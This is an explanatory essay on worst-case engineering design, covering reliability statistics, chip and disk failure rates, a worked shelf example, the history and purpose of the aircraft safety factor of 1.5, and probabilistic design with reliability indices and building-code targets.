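# Designing computer hardware for worst-case parameters: safety margins, reliability and trust

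## What reliability means and the case for worst-case design

Worst-case design is a method for engineering products that must work in conditions nobody can know exactly beforehand. The designer lists what might vary, such as loads, temperatures and material strengths, looks for the least favourable combination, and makes the product good enough to work under it. Bridge builders, aircraft makers and circuit designers all use some form of this method. In computer hardware, it largely determines how fast a chip may run and how much voltage it needs. The machines that train and run AI systems are designed this way too.

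The aim of the method is reliability, a word with a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech.

### Reliability as a probability

Reliability is the probability that an item performs as required over a given time interval under given conditions, according to the standard definition in the electrical industry's official vocabulary (Electropedia, *reliability*, 2015). Those conditions include how people operate the item, the stress on it, its environment and its maintenance. For an interval from time zero to time t, engineers write the probability as R(t). Adams, in *Reliability*, a short NASA tutorial, lists four parts of a complete statement of reliability: a probability, a function, a length of time and a set of conditions. The tutorial's example is an aircraft navigation set with a 0.9991 probability of working as required for the next ten hours in flight, a figure that would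 be meaningless without the stated time and conditions.

Reliability, R(t), falls over time. In the notation of *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, R(t) = 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the fraction of a population that has failed by time t. The failure rate, h(t), is the rate at which the units still working at time t are failing at that moment. It equals f(t) / R(t), where f(t) is the slope of F(t). For most products, a plot of h(t) against age looks like the side view of a bathtub. The rate starts high and drops quickly over the first weeks or months, stays roughly flat for most of the useful life, and climbs again as materials wear out.

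On the flat stretch, where the failure rate λ is constant, reliability is R(t) = e^(−λt) and the average life is 1/λ. Engineers call this average the mean time to failure for items they discard and the mean time between failures (MTBF) for items they repair, though people often mix up the two terms. A constant rate suits causes of failure that don't depend on the item's age. NIST gives the arrival of cosmic-ray particles as an example.

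Chips fail so rarely that manufacturers measure their failure rates in FIT, short for "failure in time". The chip maker Renesas and Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* both define one FIT as one failure per billion device-hours. Device-hours are the number of devices multiplied by the hours each one runs, so a thousand chips running for a million hours and a million chips running for a thousand hours both total a billion. Texas Instruments also offers a tool that estimates the FIT rate of most of its parts.

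A long mean time between failures is easy to misread. Suppose a disk drive's data sheet gives a mean of 1,000,000 hours, or 114 years. Nobody has ever run a disk that long. The figure describes a failure rate of one per million hours, or 1,000 FIT. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that a given disk survives its first year is e^(−0.00876), about 0.991. Someone who owns 100,000 of these disks should expect to lose about 870 that year, more than two a day. If the failure rate did stay constant for 114 years, only e^(−1) of the disks, or 37 per cent, would still be running at the end. Reliability Analytics, which offers online reliability calculators, gives the example of a system with a mean of 700 hours, whose chance of running for 700 hours without a failure is also 37 per cent. Lockwood explains that most items fail before the mean because a unit can outlive it by any amount but cannot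 last less than zero hours, so a few very long lives pull the average up.

The data-sheet figure may also be wrong for the conditions in which the disk is used. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, studied replacement records for about 100,000 disks in large computer installations, most of them from the early 2000s. The data sheets implied that at most 0.88 per cent of disks would fail each year. Operators commonly replaced 2 to 4 per cent a year, and 13 per cent on some systems. The replacement rate also rose with age from early on, when it should have been flat according to the bathtub curve. Some replaced disks may not have failed, since customers also remove disks that look suspicious, and one vendor reported finding nothing wrong with 43 per cent of the disks returned to it. But reducing the common range by 43 per cent still leaves 1.1 to 2.3 per cent, which is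 above what the data sheets implied.

Even a correct mean doesn't show the shape of the distribution. Adams compares two products with a mean life of 100 hours and asks which to take on a ten-hour mission. The first has a constant failure rate, and its ten-hour reliability is 0.905. The lives of the second are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 hours, and its ten-hour reliability is 0.988. The first product is about eight times as likely to fail on the mission.

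All of this assumes that there are failures to count. NIST calls it a paradox that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the data that would prove it. A thousand chips tested for a year accumulate 8.76 million device-hours, and if their true failure rate is 10 FIT, the expected number of failures is less than one tenth. Yet a large machine needs parts about that reliable. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a thousand parts with a reliability of 0.999 each make a machine with a reliability of 0.37. Manufacturers can raise the temperature or voltage to make chips fail sooner, but then they need a theory to translate the results to normal use. Testing finished products for ordinary lengths of time will not establish their reliability, so a buyer needs some further reason to expect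 them to work.

### Safety, security, correctness

A reliable machine can still be unsafe or insecure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define reliability as continuity of correct service, safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and security as the combination of confidentiality, protection against unauthorised changes, and availability to authorised users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish safety from security more briefly. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. For example, a lift that never leaves the ground floor is safe but unreliable, and a server that runs for ten years without failing while copying its owner's files to a stranger is reliable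 but insecure.

A system is correct if it meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what people need. Avižienis and colleagues therefore say that a service can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification was inadequate. In civil aviation, the second kind of failure seems to be the one that kills people. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accidents of modern aircraft were caused by a failure to check the system against its safety requirements, and all the system failures behind such accidents came from flaws in the requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

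A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong service to the user. For example, a transistor that is too slow in a processor's multiplier is a fault, which lies dormant until a program runs a multiplication that depends on that transistor. The wrong product, stored in the processor's memory, is an error. It does no harm if the program discards it, but if it appears on a customer's bank statement, that is a failure.

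### A shelf with uncertain books

Few people weigh their books before putting up a shelf, or test the board to see what load breaks it. Suppose a chipboard shelf is 800 mm long and 200 mm deep and rests on a support at each end. Three parameters (quantities that affect whether the design works) are uncertain. Each has a nominal value, which is the one on the label or in the plan, and a range in which the true value might lie. The figures here are illustrative.

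| Parameter | Nominal value | Range | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load F, at the middle of the shelf | 300 N (about 30 kg) | 0 to 600 N | 600 N |
| Thickness h | 18 mm | 17 to 19 mm | 17 mm |
| Bending strength of the board | 14 MPa | 10 to 18 MPa | 10 MPa |

The shelf must not break, so the greatest stress in the board must stay below the board's strength. For a board of length L, depth b and thickness h, with a load F at the middle, that stress is 3FL / (2bh²). With the nominal values, the stress is 5.6 MPa, well below the strength of 14 MPa. With the least favourable values, the stress is 12.5 MPa and the strength is only 10 MPa, so the shelf breaks.

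The operating envelope is the full set of possible combinations of load, thickness and strength within their ranges. Worst-case design means meeting the requirement at the least favourable point of the envelope. A 22 mm board, which might really measure 21 mm, meets the requirement because the stress at that point is 8.2 MPa and the strength is still 10 MPa. The shelf now has a safety margin (strength minus stress) of 1.8 MPa and a safety factor (strength divided by stress) of about 1.2. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) sets out these usual terms.

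Stress always rises with load and falls with board thickness, and a stronger board can always withstand more of it. A shelf that survives the heaviest load on the thinnest, weakest board will therefore survive every other combination within the limits, so one calculation is enough. The formula is also conservative because it assumes all the books are at the middle of the shelf. The same weight spread evenly would produce half the stress.

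Electronic circuits have the same structure with more parameters. ECSS's *Worst case analysis* (2011), a handbook for European space projects, lists the usual sources of variation: the initial tolerance of the parts, ageing, temperature, electrical connections to other equipment, radiation, and electromagnetic interference. The analyst starts from a reference condition, usually a new part at room temperature, and adds the drift from each source up to the end of the mission. Engineers separately assess sudden part failures and upsets caused by a single particle of radiation. NASA's *Design and Analysis of Electronic Circuits for Worst Case Environments* describes the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rule that every circuit must be designed to stay within its limits for the whole mission under the worst possible variations of parts and environment. The Viking, Voyager, Galileo and Magellan missions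 all used this rule.

Finding a chip's worst case can be the hard part of designing for it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Challenge of Defining Worst Case*, João Geada of the simulation company ANSYS gives typical temperature limits of −40 °C to 120 °C, or −60 °C to 150 °C inside a car, and says engineers know these limits but not where within them the worst case lies. The shelf has a single worst corner because moving each parameter in one direction always makes it worse. In a circuit, the same change may help in one place and hurt in another, and the worst point also depends on what the chip is computing.

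### The argument and its five premises

The reasoning behind the shelf is general. Here p is a complete list of parameter values, E is the envelope, and g(p) is the margin that the theory predicts at p (for the shelf, strength minus stress). The designer shows that g(p) is above zero for every p in E. The finished object has some actual list of values, p*, which nobody knows. If p* lies in E, then g(p*) is above zero, and if the theory is right, the object works. The designer can conclude this without knowing p*, just as someone who knows that every egg in a box is fresh knows that any egg taken from it is fresh.

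The logic is sound, so any doubt has to fall on what goes into it. There are five premises:

1. *The envelope premise.* Real loads and properties stay inside the envelope. Nobody owns more than 60 kg of books, and no board of this grade is weaker than 10 MPa.
2. *The model premise.* The theory predicts behaviour correctly throughout the envelope. The bending formula holds for chipboard, and the supports do not give way before the board does.
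3. *The build premise.* The unit as built matches the design. The shop sold a 22 mm board of the right grade, and whoever put it up placed the supports 800 mm apart.
4. *The ageing premise.* The unit keeps matching the design as it ages. Ten years of damp and steady load do not bring the strength below 10 MPa.
5. *The interference premise.* Nobody pushes the unit outside the envelope on purpose, by standing on the shelf, say, or sawing halfway through it from below.

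The build, ageing and interference premises could be part of the envelope premise, since each describes a way for p* to end up outside E, but they are worth separating because they need different evidence. Records of past loads support the envelope premise, inspection supports the build premise, and tests of old or artificially aged parts support the ageing premise. The interference premise needs other evidence, because we can learn little from these sources about someone who wants to cause a failure.

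Reliability is a probability, but the argument contains no probabilities. If the five premises together guarantee that the object works, its reliability over a given period is at least the probability that all five hold throughout that period. It can be higher, because an object sometimes works even when a premise is false. For example, an unusually strong board will probably hold 65 kg of books.

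### What the argument buys, and the price

The main advantage of worst-case design is that engineers do not need to know parameters exactly. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, described this as a basic difference between engineering and science in his book *Radical Abundance*, quoted by Farnam Street. If predictions are off by as much as 10 per cent for unknown reasons, a scientist has a puzzle to work on, but an engineer may see no problem: "Add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on." *Is this a science problem, or an engineering problem?* quotes a passage from Drexler's blog in which science aims to describe exactly all the parameters of a whole class of systems, while engineering only has to ensure that the parameters of the thing it makes "equal or exceed" those in the design. That phrase suits strength better than the output of a power supply, which can be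 too high as well as too low. A power supply's design needs both upper and lower limits, but it still does not need the exact value.

Worst-case design does require correct ranges for the parameters. One analysis then covers every unit of the same design, so nobody has to measure each one, and other engineers can use the product without studying its insides. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an essay by a physicist who used to work at an engineering firm, describes the kind of guarantee these engineers rely on, such as that a sensor will report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits, as long as its surroundings stay within stated bounds.

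Worst-case design makes nearly every unit better than it needs to be. The thicker shelf takes 22 per cent more chipboard, and most owners will never load it to 60 kg. Safety margins make an aircraft heavier. They make a chip run slower than most copies could manage, and it uses more energy because it gets more voltage than most copies require. Margins also accumulate. Brahma and colleagues describe design teams that each add a margin without knowing what the others have added. If four teams in a row add 10 per cent, the product carries 46 per cent, perhaps without anyone having decided on that total. Each further step of reliability also tends to require a greater sacrifice than the one before. One commenter on the sensor essay, with long experience of large cloud systems, put the turning point at about 99.9 per cent. In that commenter's experience, going beyond it means leaving out features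 and making changes more slowly, as well as spending more money.

Engineers do not always design for the full worst case. NASA describes the strictest form of worst-case analysis, which sets every part to its extreme value at once, as the most pessimistic estimate of how a circuit will perform. Experienced reviewers estimated in 1991 that even a competent designer's circuit had only about an even chance of passing all the worst-case criteria. NASA generally recommends requiring this analysis for hardware that nobody can service, such as a spacecraft, and accepts milder statistical methods for equipment that someone can repair or recalibrate.

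## Safety factors for loads and materials

The designer of the shelf took one pessimistic value for each parameter and checked that the board would hold. Aircraft engineers assume a high load and weak metal, but they also require the metal to carry considerably more than that load. The required ratio of the metal's strength to the load is called the safety factor. Its usual value for American aircraft has been 1.5 since the 1930s, although engineers still disagree about its purpose.

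### Limit load and ultimate load

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which contains the US rules for large passenger aircraft, sets strength requirements at two levels. Limit load is the highest load engineers expect in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by the safety factor. At limit load the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation, so a wing may flex but must spring back. At ultimate load the wing may stay bent, but it must hold for at least three seconds without breaking.

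Limit load is partly a matter of choice, since nobody knows the strongest gust an aircraft will ever meet and rule-makers have to pick conditions that seem severe enough. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, compared the national rules of the time. Under the American rules, a heavy aircraft pulling out of a dive had to bear a limit load of 2.5 times its weight, and therefore an ultimate load of 3.75 times its weight. The American and British rules specified vertical gusts of about 66 feet per second at low speed, 50 at cruising speed and 25 in a dive.

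Engineers can also define limit load statistically. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a NASA paper by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, mentions two criteria: a load that an aircraft exceeds once in its lifetime and, for spacecraft, a load three standard deviations from the mean of the expected distribution. Under either definition, some vehicle will eventually exceed its limit load.

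### Assuming weak metal

Two pieces of the same alloy rarely break at exactly the same stress. A designer who used the average strength would be too optimistic about roughly half of them. The rule on this point, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires strength values that come from enough tests to support a statistical claim, and the claim depends on what would happen if the part broke:

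- If the load passes through a single part, whose failure would destroy the integrity of the component, the metal must reach the stated strength with 99 per cent probability and 95 per cent confidence. Engineers call this an A-basis value.
- If other parts would safely take over the load, the requirement is 90 per cent probability with 95 per cent confidence. This is a B-basis value.

The 99 per cent is the share of all pieces of the alloy that are at least as strong as the stated value. Engineers can test only a sample, and a sample that happens to contain strong pieces will make the alloy look stronger than it is. They therefore need a method of calculation that, for at least 95 per cent of the samples they might have drawn, would give a value low enough for 99 per cent of all pieces to meet.

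One such method is to state the strength of the weakest piece in the sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of all pieces are weaker than a strength x. The stated value will be too high only if every piece in the sample is stronger than x, and for n pieces the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5 per cent when n is 299, so an A-basis value takes 299 tests by this method. A B-basis value takes 29, the first n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 5 per cent.

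Fewer tests are needed if the strengths follow a normal distribution. The stated value is then the sample's average minus k standard deviations, where k comes from published statistical tables. For a sample of 30, k is 3.06 for an A-basis value and 1.78 for a B-basis value. With unlimited testing, these would fall to 2.33 and 1.28, so part of the deduction allows for the uncertainty from testing only 30 pieces. If the 30 pieces break at an average of 450 MPa with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the A-basis value is 419 MPa and the B-basis value is 432 MPa.

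A manufacturer can avoid some of this pessimism by testing a specimen from each item before using it. Under the rules, items that pass this "premium selection" can have higher design values.

### From limit load to thickness

Suppose a flat strap, 100 mm wide and made of the alloy above, joins two parts of a wing, and nothing else would carry the load if it broke. The strongest pull engineers expect in service is 100 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of ten tonnes. The figures are illustrative, but the steps are standard.

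1. The ultimate load is 1.5 × 100 kN, or 150 kN.
2. The strap is a single part, so its design strength is the A-basis value of 419 MPa, which is 419 newtons per square millimetre. To hold 150,000 N it needs a thickness of 150,000 / (100 × 419), or 3.58 mm.
3. The strap must also not stretch permanently at limit load. If the alloy starts to do so at 330 MPa (its yield strength, also an A-basis value), this requires 100,000 / (100 × 330), or 3.03 mm. The first requirement is stricter, so 3.58 mm is the minimum.
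4. The engineer picks a standard 4 mm sheet, which by the same calculation will hold 167.6 kN.

Aerospace engineers then report a "margin of safety". Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) define it in *White Paper on Factors of Safety* as the load that the part can bear divided by the product of the limit load and the safety factor, minus one. For the strap this is 167.6 / 150 − 1, or 0.12. A margin of zero means that the part exactly meets the requirement, including the safety factor of 1.5.

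Other sources define these terms differently. Raju and colleagues note that many mechanical engineering textbooks define the safety factor as the load the part can bear divided by the limit load, and the margin as that factor minus one. By that convention, this strap has a factor of 1.68 and a margin of 0.68. The safety margin as defined for the shelf is the difference between the two loads, which puts this strap 67.6 kN above limit load. Someone comparing two products by their margins needs to know which definition each manufacturer used.

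An average piece of this alloy breaks at 450 MPa, which is above the strength value used in the design. An average 4 mm strap therefore breaks at 180 kN, or 1.8 times limit load. The safety factor provides most of that reserve. Rounding up to a standard sheet thickness adds about 12 per cent, and the cautious strength value adds another 7 per cent.

The thickness used in a calculation may be less pessimistic than it was for the shelf. Zipay and colleagues quote the Space Shuttle's rule for strength-critical parts, which had engineers calculate stress from the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum, whichever was smaller. A part could therefore pass inspection and still be 9 per cent thinner than the calculation assumed. If engineers combined this rule with an aircraft's safety factor of 1.5, a part that thin with a margin of zero would break at 1.36 times limit load instead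 of 1.5. For the International Space Station, which had to last more than 15 years with little prospect of repair, engineers used the minimum thickness for pressure vessels and for structure with only one load path.

### How engineers arrived at 1.5

People have probably always made things stronger than strictly necessary, but they seem to have started putting a number on the excess only in the nineteenth century. According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, the earliest use of the term "factor of safety" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history from the US Air Force, quote a 1900 letter from Wilbur Wright telling his father that his new machine would bear about five times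 his weight.

American engineers of the 1920s did not yet separate the expected load from the safety factor. They designed each type of aircraft to a single breaking load, which they assumed was about twice what it would meet in flight. Flight tests soon undermined this assumption. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled sharply out of a dive and recorded 7.8g in a fighter with a design breaking point of 8.5g, a factor of about 1.1. The Army raised the requirement for fighters to 12g, but by 1930 test pilots had reached 9g, which left a factor of 1.33. Muller and Schmid conclude that the supposed factor of 2 had been "more of an opinion".

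The Air Corps added the factor of 1.5 to its requirements in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail. Two reports from about that time used the same flight measurements, in which the loads on a fighter's tail came to two thirds of the design load. One report assumed that the proper factor was 2 and concluded that the requirements were too low, while the other assumed 1.5 and found them about right. The measurements could not show which factor was right, because using them to judge the requirements meant assuming a factor first.

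In March 1934 the Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a general requirement in its design handbook. Engineers had noticed that pilots regularly flew at two thirds of the design breaking load, and sometimes more, without damaging the structure. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favoured 1.5 partly because a factor of 2 would have forced pilots of existing aircraft to accept lower limits. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification of 1936, later said that the figure had begun as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations". Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, write that nobody could have justified it statistically at the time.

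The factor of 1.5 did not come from the properties of aluminium, although Raju and colleagues repeat the rival claim that it did. In their account, the alloy 17ST broke at 1.5 times its yield strength, so a part that just avoided permanent stretching at limit load would break at 1.5 times limit load, and one thickness would satisfy both requirements. But the table of old materials in Zipay and colleagues' paper gives ordinary 17ST sheet a ratio of 1.72. The alloy with a ratio near 1.5 was 24ST, which came into use after the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tail loads. The new alloy may have made the factor more convenient.

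By Ebner's account, Britain required a safety factor of 2.0 until 1936 and later moved to 1.5, while Germany settled on 1.8. The German aircraft were not necessarily stronger, because the factor multiplies the limit load, and a higher factor on a lower limit load can give the same breaking load. For very heavy aircraft, the breaking loads were almost equal, at 3.75 times the aircraft's weight under the American rules and 3.6 times under the German ones.

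The present wording of the American rule, section 25.303, dates from 1970, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* still required a factor of 1.5 in 2026 unless another rule specified otherwise.

Spacecraft commonly use a safety factor of 1.4. Air Force engineers chose that value to save weight on the boosters of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane. They meant it for that vehicle alone, and paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. Other programmes copied the 1.4, and NASA's programmes accepted it without the 1.1. When NASA wrote a common standard in the 1990s, a working group of its structural engineers chose 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures, with or without a crew aboard.

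Lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 reduces structural weight by only 4 per cent, according to a formula cited by Zipay and colleagues. The formula was fitted to aluminium aircraft of 1930 to 1950 and has weight varying as the factor to the power 0.604. They also estimate the added risk with a deliberately simple model, in which loads follow a normal distribution and every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If limit load lies at three standard deviations, a single load has a chance of about 3 in a million of breaking a structure with a factor of 1.5, and about 13 in a million with 1.4. Real loads need not follow a normal distribution at such extremes, so the fourfold increase is only a rough guide. NASA has compensated for lower factors in other ways, for example by updating a rocket's guidance software on the day of launch to keep wind loads down.

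### What the factor is for

Hansson, a philosopher of technology, draws on standard accounts of structural mechanics to list five things that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Ebner's older list for aircraft is similar. Zipay and colleagues at NASA call much of this a misconception. They say the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance, but not analysis errors, variation in material strength, poor design, or manufacturing mistakes. Raju and colleagues, also at NASA, say almost the opposite about loads and analysis.

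| Source of trouble | Hansson | Ebner | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads higher than expected | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ordinary scatter in material strength | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Imperfect theory or analysis | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Unknown or poorly understood ways of failing | Covered | Not listed | Not listed | Not covered |
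| Mistakes in design | Covered | Not listed | Not covered | Not listed |

Some of this conflict comes from differences in what else protects the structure. Hansson is describing engineering in general, which includes designers who apply one large factor to an average strength and have no other protection. An aircraft engineer uses A-basis values, which already allow for weak metal, so the factor of 1.5 does not have to. The engineer also has inspectors to catch misdrilled holes and load tests to check the analysis.

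A reserve can also cover problems it was not intended for, because extra metal resists a load whatever the reason for the shortfall elsewhere. Zipay and colleagues accept that the factor sometimes saves a badly made part, but they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence". They rightly forbid engineers to count on it, because reserve used up by one problem is not available for another. Suppose the true stress in a zero-margin strap is 20 per cent higher than the engineer calculated. The strap will break at 1.25 times limit load instead of 1.5, so a gust 30 per cent over the limit, which it should have survived, will destroy it.

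After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, tests showed that metal from the rings that attached the boosters to the fuel tank was weaker than the design required, which reduced the safety factor. The accident board told NASA to restore the factor of 1.4 and replace the deficient material. According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor was never meant to cover weak metal.

Their historical argument is less convincing. They reason that the factor is older than digital computers and modern structural software, so no part of it can allow for those tools' errors. But engineers also made errors when calculating by hand, and people in the 1930s gave this as a reason for the factor. According to Muller and Schmid, the Air Corps called its original 50 per cent addition to tail loads the "factor of safety for material". The report that favoured 1.5 described the 50 per cent as an allowance for imperfect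 materials, approximate analysis and poor knowledge of loads. When a senior engineer at the Air Corps' research centre considered lowering the factor in 1939, it was successfully defended on the grounds of fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis, variations in sheet thickness and even damage from shell fire. Perhaps the factor covered all of these at first, and nobody reduced it when better testing and material statistics made some of the allowance unnecessary.

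Current practice also conflicts with a narrow reading. For the Swift space telescope, NASA used a factor of 1.4 for strength-tested hardware and 2.0 for hardware checked only by analysis. The higher factor makes sense only as an allowance for mistakes that a test would have revealed. Zipay and colleagues object to using 2.0 as an excuse not to test, and they are right that an engineer who misunderstands how the load travels through a structure may be wrong by more than a factor of two. But a larger factor still covers more of the smaller errors.

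Raju and colleagues' statement that the factor does not allow for uncertain loads is also hard to reconcile with their own survey of NASA projects. The shuttle's external fuel tank needed a factor of only 1.25 for highly predictable loads, such as steady thrust and weight, and 1.4 for the rest. If uncertainty about loads were irrelevant to the factor, there would be no reason for the difference.

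Hansson's list also includes errors that nobody has thought of, and these are hard to dismiss. Engineers can collect statistics on the strength of an alloy, but not on a failure mechanism they have never seen, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can be adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Hansson takes this as a reason to keep factors alongside probabilities of failure, though that is disputed. Zipay and colleagues soundly advise designers to do every other job as if the factor did not exist, but Hansson's broader list seems closer to the truth as an explanation of why aircraft survive their designers' mistakes. Of the five premises, the factor officially supports the envelope premise and a small part of the build premise, and in practice it also protects against modest failures of the model premise.

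### When aircraft exceed limit load

The premise that real loads stay inside the envelope is sometimes false for aircraft. Zipay and colleagues list airliners that broke up in flight after exceeding limit load, though they stress that such cases are rare. In 1966 a Boeing 707 flying as BOAC Flight 911 met turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, that imposed a gust load "considerably in excess of the design limit". The same year a BAC One-Eleven flew into a line of storms over Nebraska and broke apart, killing all 42 people on board. In 1981 a tornado near Rotterdam destroyed a Fokker F28 with 17 people aboard.

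Other aircraft survived. In 1979 a Boeing 727 flying as TWA Flight 841 rolled over, fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded the maximum speed for its type. It landed with substantial damage, and eight people had minor injuries. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled and dived 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g. That is twice the American limit of 2.5g that Ebner gives for heavy aircraft, and well above the ultimate figure of 3.75g. If the 747 had the same limit, the safety factor alone does not explain its survival. The aircraft was near the end of a Pacific crossing and had burned much of its fuel, so each g put less force on the wings. Its metal was probably also stronger than the design values, like the metal in the average strap.

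The engineers picked these dramatic cases to make a point, so the proportion of survivors is not meaningful. The cases do show that loads can exceed the limit load, and that even a factor of 1.5 is not enough in some storms. The Air Corps knew this when it adopted the factor. Muller and Schmid describe a calculation showing that fighters would have had to be designed for 15.75g to cover the highest recorded loads. The engineers rejected this because of the added weight and lost performance, and accepted that a pilot could fly outside the envelope.

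Loads can also fall outside the envelope for reasons other than weather. The 747's captain failed to use the rudder after the engine lost power. A Lauda Air Boeing 767, another example from Zipay and colleagues, broke up over Thailand in 1991 because a thrust reverser, a device for slowing the aircraft after landing, deployed in flight. On the first shuttle mission, the pressure wave from the boosters had a higher frequency than engineers had predicted. It matched a natural bending frequency of the orbiter, and a strut buckled. The load was outside the envelope because the prediction was wrong, so the envelope premise and the model premise both failed.

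Operators can sometimes keep loads within the assumed envelope by changing how they use a vehicle. In 1999 NASA engineers found that part of *Columbia*'s tail fell short of the required margin. They changed the shuttle's ascent path to keep the load below the critical level, rather than strengthening the tail immediately. The new path slightly reduced the chance of being able to launch. NASA lifted the restriction after later flights provided better measurements of the load.

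## Safety factors compared with probabilities of failure

A safety factor of 1.5 means that a part is 1.5 times as strong as its load requires. How often such parts break also depends on how much loads and strengths vary, so many engineers prefer to choose an acceptable probability of failure and work back from it to the strength they need.

### From a factor to a probability

If R is the strength, or resistance, of a part and S is the load on it, the safety factor is R/S and the safety margin is R − S. According to TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Design*, engineers need only check that the factor is above one if they know both values almost exactly and the theory is nearly perfect. Otherwise R and S are random variables, whose possible values have different probabilities, and the part fails if the margin is negative.

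Suppose that R and S are independent and normally distributed. The margin is then normally distributed too. Its mean is the mean of R minus the mean of S, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their variances, since scatter in either quantity adds to scatter in the difference. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

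β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The table applies this formula to three imaginary parts with an average load of 100.

| Average strength | Factor (ratio of averages) | Standard deviations of strength and load | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
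| 150 | 1.5 | 15 and 10 | 2.77 | 0.28% (1 in 360) |
| 150 | 1.5 | 7.5 and 5 | 5.55 | 1.45 in 100 million (1 in 69 million) |
| 200 | 2.0 | 40 and 20 | 2.24 | 1.3% (1 in 79) |

Halving the scatter leaves the safety factor at 1.5 but makes failure about 190,000 times less likely. The part with a factor of 2 is the most likely of the three to fail, because its strength and load vary so much.

The factor in the table compares average strength with average load. An aircraft factor of 1.5 leaves a larger margin than the same factor in the table because it is based on limit load and a cautious strength value. That strength value is lower for alloys whose strength varies more.

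Loads and strengths are often not normally distributed. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a general definition of β that covers these cases. Engineers first calculate the probability of failure by any suitable method, then convert it to the β that would give the same probability for a normal variable. For β between 1 and 4, the probability is very roughly 10 to the power −β.

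A common method of calculation finds the most likely combination of values at which the part fails, which engineers call the design point. For the part with a β of 2.77, load and strength both equal 115.4 at this point. The load is 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and the strength, which varies more, is 2.3 below its own. The design point resembles the least favourable point of worst-case design, but it is based on probabilities instead of fixed limits.

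### Target values in building codes

The Eurocodes, the European standards for buildings and bridges, have a central target of β = 3.8 for a working life of 50 years, which means a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 over that period. National authorities make the final choice, according to *EN 1990 Eurocode*, a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee (Formichi, 2025). Vrouwenvelder gives the targets as 3.3 (1 in 2,000) where failure would have minor consequences and 4.3 (1 in 120,000) where the consequences would be severe.

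In theory, the best target minimises the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, so it should depend on the cost of safety as well as the consequences of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from an international committee on structural safety, takes the cost of safety into account. For offices and apartment buildings it normally recommends a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. The recommended probability rises to 50 in 100,000 where extra safety is expensive and falls to 0.5 in 100,000 where it is cheap. The reason for accepting a hundredfold difference in risk between buildings whose collapse would do similar harm is that money spent where safety is cheap prevents more collapses. The Eurocode targets do not take the cost of safety into account, and Vrouwenvelder describes the choice of target as an unsolved problem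 among code writers.

Few engineers calculate β for an ordinary building. Code writers calculate it beforehand for many typical structures and turn the target value into partial factors, which are separate safety factors for each kind of load and material. An engineer multiplies the loads by their factors, divides the strengths by theirs, and checks that the structure can still carry the loads.

Vrouwenvelder describes a simple way to derive partial factors for normally distributed variables. The design value of a quantity is its mean times (1 − αβV), where V is the standard deviation divided by the mean and β is the target reliability index. The number α lies between −1 and 1, reflects how much the quantity contributes to the risk, and is negative for loads. The partial factor is the ratio between this design value and the characteristic value, a standard figure that engineers look up. If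 V is 0.10 for both strength and load, α is 0.8 for strength and −0.7 for load, and β is 3.8, the design strength is about 0.70 times the mean strength and the design load is about 1.27 times the mean load.

1. The design strength is 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 0.696 times the mean strength.
2. The characteristic strength is usually a value that 95 per cent of pieces exceed. Here that is 1 − 1.64 × 0.10, or 0.836 times the mean. The partial factor for strength is 0.836 / 0.696, or 1.20.
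3. The design load is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 1.27 times the mean load. If the characteristic load is simply the mean, the partial factor for load is also 1.27.
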